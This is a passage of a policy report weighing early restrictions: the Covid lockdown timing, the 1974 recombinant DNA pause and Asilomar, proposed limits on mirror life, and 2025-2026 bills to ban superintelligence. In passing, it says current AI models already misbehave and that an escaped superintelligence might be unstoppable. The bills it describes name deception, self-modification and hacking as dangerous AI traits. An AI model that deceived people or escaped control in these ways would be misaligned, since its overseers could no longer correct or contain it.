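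Locking down a week earlier could easily have reduced the total cost, because the lockdown could have ended much sooner. Suppose that a lockdown halves infections every two weeks and that the government lifts it once they fall to a set level. If it starts a week late, with five times as many infections, it needs about 33 extra days to reach that level, so it ends 40 days later. In the worked example in the first section of this report, a restriction cost the same whether it came early or late, but in a growing epidemic a late restriction can be both less effective and more expensive.

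Events that autumn offer some support for this. The inquiry found that Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown, while England relied on weak measures and locked down again on 5 November. The two countries differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

The calculation also assumes that a government knows when it will stop. None of the four British governments had a plan for ending the first lockdown when it began, and Ford's vaccination programme also had no plan for ending. A government that locks down early without such a plan may keep the restrictions too long, or lift them too soon and have to impose them again.

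### A global lockdown in December 2019

People who want to pause AI development sometimes use the pandemic as a precedent. In the online debate where Matthew Barnett set out his doubts about a taboo on AI, a supporter of a pause compared asking for one to asking for a global lockdown in December 2019, before people were dying in large numbers. The supporter's point was that it is extremely hard politically to persuade people to give something up before they can see the danger, even if the danger is real.

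That is a fair description of the politics, but a global lockdown would also have been the wrong decision given what anyone knew in December 2019. Doctors in Wuhan were seeing a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. The outside world had less evidence that the disease spread between people than the CDC had about swine flu at Fort Dix. A rule that required a global lockdown in December 2019 would also have required one in 1976, and probably during several other outbreaks that turned out to be minor.

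Much cheaper measures would have been justified by then, and some years earlier. In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a flu pandemic. According to Mindplex, it exposed severe shortages of protective equipment, ventilators and hospital beds, but officials changed little afterwards. The inquiry found that in early 2020 Britain could not test enough people to see how far the virus had spread. More testing capacity would have been useful in almost any epidemic, and it would have let ministers act sooner without guessing.

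The case for acting early on AI resembles the case for an early lockdown in two ways. AI systems are improving fast and restrictions would take time to agree and enforce, so if a government waited for clear danger, the systems it eventually restricted would be more capable than the ones that had alarmed it. Developers may also discover a dangerous ability only some time after a model has acquired it, which would delay the warning.

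But by March 2020 the virus existed, researchers had estimates of how fast it spread and how often it killed, and the harm itself was doubling. In AI, researchers can track computing power and performance on tests, but nobody knows how to convert those into a probability of catastrophe. Rapid growth in these measures therefore does not show how close the danger is, or whether it exists.

Acting late may also help less with AI than it did with Covid-19. The inquiry judged that the British lockdown came late but still saved lives, whereas an escaped superintelligence might be impossible to stop. That possibility is a reason to act before the danger is certain, but it does not show how likely the danger is.

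Supporters of a pause can reasonably reply that AI in 2026 is well past the stage Covid-19 had reached in December 2019, since existing models already misbehave in ways that outsiders can observe. Their opponents can reply that the recruits at Fort Dix were also ill. The virus infected at least 200 people there but did not spread beyond the base.

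## The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, several of them pioneers of recombinant DNA, asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with it. The technique had harmed nobody, and no government had ordered a pause. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules. Recombinant DNA turned out to be far safer than the eleven had feared.

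### Genes from one species in another

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. The method that made this easy has three steps:

1. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts both pieces of DNA, leaving "sticky" ends that bond to any other end cut by the same enzyme.
2. A second enzyme, ligase, seals the join. One of the pieces is often a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to each other.
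3. A bacterium, usually *E. coli*, takes up the new ring and copies it as it multiplies, so a single cell grows into a colony that carries the foreign gene.

The worry began with an experiment planned in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. After she described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

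Some of the evidence was reassuring. Makers of an early polio vaccine had accidentally contaminated some batches with SV40, but data on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. Scientists reviewed those data at a meeting in January 1973, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Francis Black, a Yale scientist at the meeting, suggested that controlling cancer might justify five or ten deaths. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that those who died might have no connection to the research.

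Later that year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics, and grew the result in *E. coli*. When Boyer described this at a conference in June, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy gave the job to Berg.

### What the letter asked for

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

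- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

The scientists who proposed the pause also asked colleagues to think carefully before putting animal DNA that the pause did not cover into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They wanted the NIH to draw up guidelines and an international meeting to be held early in 1975. They admitted that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would postpone or even end some worthwhile research.

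The moratorium had no fixed end date and was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and resolve the main questions. Because this condition was vague, the moratorium could have dragged on, but the planned meeting prevented this by forcing a decision within months.

No law required compliance with the moratorium, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, described it as "universally observed". Both had organised the Asilomar conference and had a reason to remember it favourably, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped experiments he had already begun and sent colleagues a 16-page memo arguing for tighter limits. In France, a government agency applied the moratorium when it reviewed grants.

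Others complied with less enthusiasm. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson was furious, partly because the journal *Nature* had dropped a word from the letter, making it seem to ban research he had been doing for years.

Mertz probably gave up the most, and she did so before the letter. By June 1972 she had made molecules that combined SV40 with a plasmid. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that she could have been the first to clone a gene in bacteria, but she destroyed the molecules because of the possible hazard. Cohen and Boyer were the first to do it, using less alarming DNA.

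### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 150 people from 13 countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar on 24 February 1975. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended.

The participants had little data and disagreed about nearly every risk. One working group put all experiments with random fragments of animal DNA into its highest hazard class, although its members knew that such experiments would eventually be needed to assess the risks. To get round this problem, the British biologist Sydney Brenner championed biological containment, the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

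On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who could sue the scientists after an accident. One suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over their research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement of their own. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards. Only four or five opposed the statement as a whole, among them Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

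Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched the precautions to the estimated risk:

| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access |
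| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making an organism that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

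An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference. The full NIH guidelines followed in mid-1976. According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), they ranked physical containment from P1, the least strict, to P4, and combined it with biological containment. Any institution that wanted NIH money had to comply.

### Four years of strict rules

The statement's risk levels were interim, and scientists would revise them up or down as they learned more. In 1977 experts at a conference in Falmouth concluded that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in most laboratories, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut germ. Around the same time, biologists discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt animal genes. A cell has to edit them out before it can use the gene, and bacteria lack the machinery to do so. A bacterium that picked up a random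 piece of animal DNA therefore probably could not use it.

The NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught them. Berg (2004) reported in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that hundreds of millions of experiments had been done without a documented hazard to public health.

The moratorium delayed a narrow set of experiments by seven months. The strict rules that replaced it lasted almost four years and covered far more research, so they probably caused most of the delay. They may also have lasted longer than necessary. At Asilomar, Anderson and a British colleague had already presented experimental evidence that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria, and one working group had made calculations similar to those that later persuaded people at Falmouth. The participants had too little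 time to absorb the evidence or the calculations. A review in 1976 might have reached the Falmouth conclusion a year sooner.

It is harder to show that patients waited longer for medicines. Under the guidelines, cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, and there were very few. Boyer's new company, Genentech, avoided the requirement by building an artificial gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. In September 1978 its scientists put the gene into bacteria to make human insulin. The rules changed how Genentech made insulin but did not obviously delay it. Berg and Singer blame the slow arrival of other products on the science, which was harder than expected.

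Competition weakened compliance. In early 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for several weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists racing to clone insulin "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

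### Was it an overreaction?

Watson had changed his mind by the second day at Asilomar and called for ending the moratorium without the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

The hazard turned out to be small. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) judge the fears "greatly overstated", but call the episode a remarkable success. Both judgments can be right, because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist. Fredrickson argues that a fair verdict on Asilomar must ignore both the absence of harm and the later benefits, since nobody knew about either in 1975.

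The pause looks reasonable by that standard. *E. coli* lives in people's intestines and exchanges genes with other bacteria. If a harmful strain had spread, nobody could have recalled it, so late action would have been close to useless. The pause delayed a few kinds of research by a few months.

Singer's question to Watson is also awkward for defenders of the pause, because if little had changed in six months, the pause had taught scientists little about the hazard. The most useful evidence came later, from research that the Asilomar rules allowed. A seven-month pause also prevents nothing if scientists then do the same experiments in the same way. The pause helped mainly by giving scientists time to agree on containment, including the weakened bacteria. If they had extended it until they had proof of safety, as some critics wanted, they would have blocked much of the work that later showed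 that most of the rules were unnecessary.

Berg was less certain than his later essays suggest. In a 1977 television interview quoted by Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, he said that speaking out had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know whether he would do it again.

### Did it win the public's trust?

Berg wrote in 2004 that the scientists' main gain was the public's trust, which they won by raising the alarm about their own work. That is at best half true, since Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during the dispute, remembers about five years of recriminations, with angry town meetings, lawsuits and bills in Congress. The scientists did avoid restrictive national legislation, and their openness may have helped.

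The fiercest local dispute was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. In the summer of 1976 the city council imposed its own three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work. It appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor, to examine the risks. In January 1977 the board recommended precautions stricter than the NIH's, but not a permanent ban. Scheffler argues that biotechnology companies later came to value such local rules because they made it easier to predict where a laboratory would be welcome. The Boston area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

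Cambridge is evidence against the fear that laypeople would have stopped the research. It is only one city, with two leading universities, but its board handled a technical subject competently.

### The questions Asilomar left out

David Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of gene splicing. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and that the moratorium should continue until the public had more say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. One organiser had asked Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, about the risks. Signer proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research, and was not invited.

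Berg and Singer said they had deliberately left out the ethical questions, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were speculative and "certainly not imminent". The organisers had acted on the risk from escaped bacteria before it was imminent, but they were willing to put off the ethics. For human genetic engineering this was defensible, because He Jiankui's edited babies were born 43 years after the meeting, which left plenty of time to discuss the ethics at other meetings.

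The scientists had only a weak excuse for ignoring commerce. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA techniques, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Both had signed the letter asking other scientists to pause. Cohen said he would not profit personally, and Stanford later argued that it could use the patent to make companies follow safety rules. Berg knew about the application but, according to the historian Matthew Cobb, worried that publicity would derail the safety talks. Most participants at Asilomar did not know about it.

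The same complaint returned in February 2025, when about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. In GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), campaigners and academics challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy and opposed letting scientists regulate themselves. The organisers had invited a more varied group than in 1975, including many young researchers, and set a much wider agenda. The meeting produced 27 statements, or "entreaties", on the governance of biotechnology. Each needed the backing of at least 30 participants, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. The 1975 meeting excluded more people and subjects, but it agreed on one set of rules, which the main funder adopted the next day.

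### Why the pause was possible

The pause depended on several conditions that rarely occur together. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew each other. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, the enzyme that made splicing easy. Public agencies paid for most of the research, so they could later make the voluntary agreement a condition of funding. The people asking for restraint were giving up their own experiments, which made it hard to accuse them of holding back rivals.

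Commercial pressure was also weak, though the Stanford patent shows it was not absent. In 1974 nobody had a product to sell. By 1977 the race for insulin had begun, and scientists were already cutting corners. A call for a moratorium that year would probably have met much more resistance. This supports Collingridge's view that a technology is easiest to control early in its development.

Berg doubted that the method would work for later disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells. In 1975 the participants wanted the science to continue and preferred to write the rules themselves, so they had a reason to compromise. People who think a line of research is wrong in principle have much less reason to compromise, as do companies with a lot of money at stake.

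An interviewee told Michigan Public (2025) that the tools for altering genes are now so cheap and widespread that it is hard to imagine another meeting like the first Asilomar. Even so, biologists are again calling for restraint before any harm has occurred. They are asking colleagues not to create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

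## Mirror life, a danger still years away

Nobody has made a mirror organism, and the scientists who raised the alarm in 2024 believe nobody is trying to. In 1974, by contrast, laboratories could already do the recombinant DNA experiments that scientists agreed to pause. If the new warning is right, people have about ten years or more to prevent the danger. But if mirror organisms would be harmless or impossible to build, restrictions could hold back useful medicines without preventing any harm.

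### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, a property chemists call chirality, or handedness. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but they do not fit the same molecules. As the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala explained in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, "My left glove won't fit my right hand". Mirror-image glucose tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories, because the body's enzymes cannot break it down.

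All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite handedness. Evolution could not produce a mirror bacterium from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once. In theory the cell would work normally on its own, since its parts would still fit each other.

Immune systems might fail to detect mirror bacteria, because immune cells use receptors that recognise molecules by their shape. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microbes that eat bacteria might leave them alone. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) compare mirror bacteria to an invasive species with few natural predators. They could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including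 humans".

The mismatch might also protect the victims. A mirror bacterium might be unable to invade cells as some ordinary germs do, according to *Mirror life* (2025), the Government Office for Science's notes of a meeting of British experts. Much of its food would also have the wrong handedness for it, though some nutrients have no handedness. The experts did not know whether the advantage of evading immune systems would outweigh the loss in ability to cause disease.

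### How its builders changed their minds

Chemists at Purdue University warned in 1992 that normal life would have no defence against mirror organisms, but the idea seemed too remote for anyone to follow up. In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were one of their favourites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool", John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). He recalls that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease was there. In 2019 the foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026).

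The alarm came from outside the field. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began looking into mirror life with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In February 2022 he described his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists, and none of them could reassure him.

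By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind after considering that immune cells have to notice an invader before the body makes antibodies. Adamala, who had shared the foundation's first grant for the work, was embarrassed not to have seen the risk herself. Glass came to fear that much of his last 20 years of research "could be setting the world up for this incredible catastrophe".

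These changes of mind deserve some weight because the researchers gave up a goal of their own. But they were reasoning from known mechanisms, with no mirror cell to test, and the hormone trials showed how badly such reasoning can mislead. Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, said the group did not have enough information to estimate the risk definitively, according to IFLScience's *What Are Mirror Bacteria And Are They A Threat To Humanity*.

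### What the warning asked for

The article appeared in *Science* in December 2024. Its 38 authors came from nine countries and included two Nobel laureates, according to Tianjin University. Myers reports in *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria* that 24 people also wrote a 299-page technical report.

They thought the capability was "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments and major advances. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates that it would take 10 to 30 years and cost about half a billion dollars. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50 years. The British experts broadly agreed on "at least decades" but could not rule out a breakthrough that would make it happen sooner. All these figures are guesses about a project nobody has seriously begun.

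Adamala and colleagues made four main recommendations:

- Nobody should create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.
- Institutions should not permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders should refuse to pay for it.
- Governments and scientists should prevent the production of certain large components, such as a complete mirror genome.
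- Governments should consider monitoring sales of some mirror-image materials and passing further laws.

They wanted no new limits on mirror-image drugs, and they wanted most research on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness to continue.

They also rejected the use of weakened bacteria, the compromise that had let recombinant DNA research resume in 1975. They argued that once a weakened mirror bacterium existed, someone could remove the weakness or copy the method to make a stronger one.

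### From a warning to a funding rule

In 2025 the Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies held meetings on mirror life. At Asilomar's fiftieth-anniversary conference, some participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and a Chinese arms control association jointly declared that mirror organisms should never exist.

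This agreement is less independent than it looks. The scientists who issued the warning helped found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Coefficient Giving helps finance, and the fund asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. The resulting book, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), records the discussion and is not a consensus report. Two of the twelve people at the British meeting had signed the *Science* article.

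Some funders acted on the warning. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy announced that they would not fund research towards mirror organisms. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium. He considered it "a simple ask" that nobody do research aimed directly at creating mirror life.

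The first binding rule on mirror life is in the US *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* of 20 July 2026 (United States Government, 2026). The policy prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of research that make germs more dangerous, and a footnote adds that this "includes creation of mirror organisms". An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal grants and be ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years.

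The policy does not stop a company or a donor from paying for the same work. Universities that take federal money must report this privately funded research, but the policy states that stopping all of it will require legislation. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror life, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the American policy.

The same article reports that scientists complained about the policy's vague wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight of research on dangerous germs, thought the policy could be both too lax and too strict. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, remain suspended. That is a real drawback, but it comes from the policy's broad language about ordinary germs. The footnote on mirror organisms blocks almost no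 research, since no researcher is known to want to make one.

### Where to draw the line

Both sides distinguish mirror molecules from mirror organisms. The molecules cannot multiply, and they are attractive as medicines because of the same property that would make a mirror bacterium dangerous. They resist breakdown by enzymes, so a dose lasts longer, and they provoke a milder immune response. One candidate, NOX-A12, is being tested against a brain cancer and leukaemia, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*.

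The dispute is about the stages in between, especially the mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and is still years from success. Zhu expects it to speed up drug discovery enormously by producing mirror-image proteins in quantity. Adamala would have research stop before anyone builds one, because she thinks it would remove too much of the difficulty of making a living mirror cell. Fady would also prefer that nobody build one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it in a cell.

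| What a rule would forbid | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Mirror organisms | Researchers could come very close to one before the rule applied |
| Mirror DNA above a set length | It could hinder the use of long mirror DNA to store data |
| Mirror ribosomes | It could slow the development of mirror-image drugs |
| All mirror molecules | It would end promising medical research |

The mirror ribosome is an example of a precursor capability, meaning that it falls short of the dangerous capability but a law can name it and test for it. Legislators who want to ban superintelligence also have to decide how far short of it the ban should begin. The American policy doesn't settle this for mirror life. It doesn't define a mirror organism, and it leaves unclear whether work on a mirror ribosome would need the special review required for research that might lead to a forbidden result.

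Even the narrowest rule, a ban on the organism itself, would make some medicines scarcer or more expensive if drug makers found no other way to produce the mirror molecules in them. Adamala and colleagues argue that drug makers can produce mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. The British experts were less sure, because chemists cannot yet make some of the most promising molecules in large amounts. Those experts described large-scale production as a key motivation for developing mirror organisms.

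### The case against early limits

Zhu (2025) argues in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* that a mirror organism is far beyond present science. His group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a cell contains hundreds to thousands of components. Nobody has assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Zhu has an interest in the outcome because restrictions could end his project, but few people know the practical difficulties better.

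He compares an early ban to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity, or molecular cloning long before genetically engineered insulin. The second comparison partly weakens his case, since Genentech had made that insulin by 1978 despite the 1974 pause and the strict rules that followed. A permanent ban on cloning genes would have been a disaster, but nobody influential in the mirror-life debate is proposing anything as broad.

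Zhu also warns that if a danger this distant justifies a moratorium, so do all sorts of dangers in chemistry, physics and computer science. This objection would be strong if only distance mattered, but few distant technologies could spread by themselves and be impossible to recall, and even fewer could be banned while nobody is working on them.

Other sceptics doubt the danger itself. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Some scientists point to glycans, sugar chains on the surface of cells. These exist in nature in both left- and right-handed forms, even on germs, and the immune system can recognise both, so it might notice a mirror bacterium.

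Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously challenged the hypothesis that mirror life could wipe out everything. This reply is weak, because it is hard to refute a claim about an organism that nobody can examine. His stronger argument is that an economic gain could not justify a risk to humanity's whole future. But taken literally, it would rule out any research that made the catastrophe slightly more likely, including the drug research that Adamala and colleagues want to protect.

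Zhu wants mirror organisms to be regulated eventually. He has joined more than a dozen researchers in a voluntary commitment not to create dangerous molecules or organisms of either handedness. He proposes using the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts as a checkpoint for legal restrictions. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so he expects governments would still have time to write rules then.

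### What waiting could teach, and what late action could do

Researchers can learn a lot before anyone builds a mirror cell. They can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, and see whether the cells respond. If the cells recognised the molecules easily, the case for strict limits would be much weaker. Fady's centre has listed such experiments that would not bring mirror life any closer. It has also run computer simulations, which suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, although the British experts had thought that some would.

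But the British experts also concluded that people will not understand many of the risks unless someone creates mirror life. Tests on separate molecules cannot show how a whole organism would behave in a forest or an ocean. In the model from the first section, this means that waiting is fairly unlikely to reveal whether the restriction is needed, so the option value of waiting is small.

Late action could achieve very little once a mirror bacterium had spread in the wild. Doctors might treat some patients, but nobody could give antibiotics to an entire ecosystem. The technical report considered releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria and concluded that this had "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm, according to Hanks in The Debrief.

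Acting at Zhu's checkpoint would happen much earlier and might work nearly as well as acting now. But it depends on the checkpoint coming first, and Adamala and colleagues think there may be routes to a mirror cell that bypass it. Governments would also have to agree on rules faster than laboratories advanced, and by then some companies might have invested large sums in mirror ribosomes. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a drug company promising to build mirror life that is "completely safe" and securely contained. Refusing that company would be easier before it had investors and patients waiting for its products.

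Some invented numbers illustrate how much harm a restriction could do and still be worthwhile. Suppose that without one there is a 20% chance that somebody eventually builds a mirror bacterium, and a 5% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. If acting now instead of at the checkpoint raises the chance of preventing the catastrophe by only ten percentage points, then under the model acting now is better as long as the restriction does less than about a thousandth as much harm as the catastrophe would. For a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, that limit is equivalent to about 800,000 deaths.

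A ban on mirror organisms alone would almost certainly do less harm than that. A ban on all mirror molecules might do more, if it kept effective cancer drugs from patients for decades. The answer is less clear for a ban that also covers mirror ribosomes, because it depends on how much extra protection the ban would provide and how many medicines it would delay. Governments could therefore ban mirror organisms now and leave mirror ribosomes legal while researchers run the immune tests.

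Under that policy, somebody would still have to decide when research on ribosomes had gone too far. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe told Ireland that many people in the field feel it is too early to regulate, but that they have not agreed on which signs would show that the time had come, or on who should watch for them.

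## Proposals to ban superintelligence before it is built

Several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, whereas nobody, as far as anyone knows, is trying to make a mirror bacterium. A ban on superintelligence would therefore interrupt work already under way, and legislators would have to decide at what point that work becomes a crime.

### The 2025 statement

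In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The first to sign included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

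The proposal is formally a moratorium, because it would end once two conditions were met. But it has no end date, and nobody is assigned to judge whether the conditions have been met. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice, it would work as a ban for as long as scientists disagreed.

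The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the institute, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5% as an opponent, including anyone undecided. The 64% is the more reliable measure of support for the statement.

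### Two bills in September 2026

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) in the US Congress.

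The British provisions below come from the published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The American provisions come from three accounts of the American bill: Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and an article in the libertarian magazine Reason.

| | British draft | American bill |
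|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that beats people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| Precursors | Computing power, four skills, and automated AI research | Six traits, among them the ability to automate AI research, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people and modify itself |
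| Rule on precursors | No work designed to improve the skills, and no automated AI research | No developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the traits |
| Immediate pause | None | All work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |

The four skills in the British draft are hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it with no more than nominal human involvement. The draft defines automated AI research as research in which AI systems shape the goals or methods without a person approving each important stage. This leaves a large loophole, because the draft sets no standard for how carefully the person must review a stage before approving it.

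Developers could not use the benefits they intended or a voluntary safety code as a defence. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order its models destroyed. The home secretary could also order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time if a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no law. This power resembles a trigger, but it depends on a minister's judgment instead of an observation agreed in advance.

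The bill is unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that it is a private member's bill, a kind that rarely passes because Parliament gives it little time. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government declined to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, but said it was exploring narrower measures. The draft covers only work done in Britain, so a developer could avoid it by moving abroad. Its supporters present it as a first step towards an international agreement, which it would oblige the government to seek. Sobel wants Britain to raise the subject when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

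The American pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need the department's permission to build or sell advanced AI. The threshold of 10^25 operations is low by current standards. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that.

The sponsors narrowed their definition before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had included any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. They also proposed a "corporate death penalty" for companies that broke the law.

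Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns for AI regulation as head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

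### When one mistake is too many

Tegmark defended a ban in a late-2025 debate with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* has the transcript.

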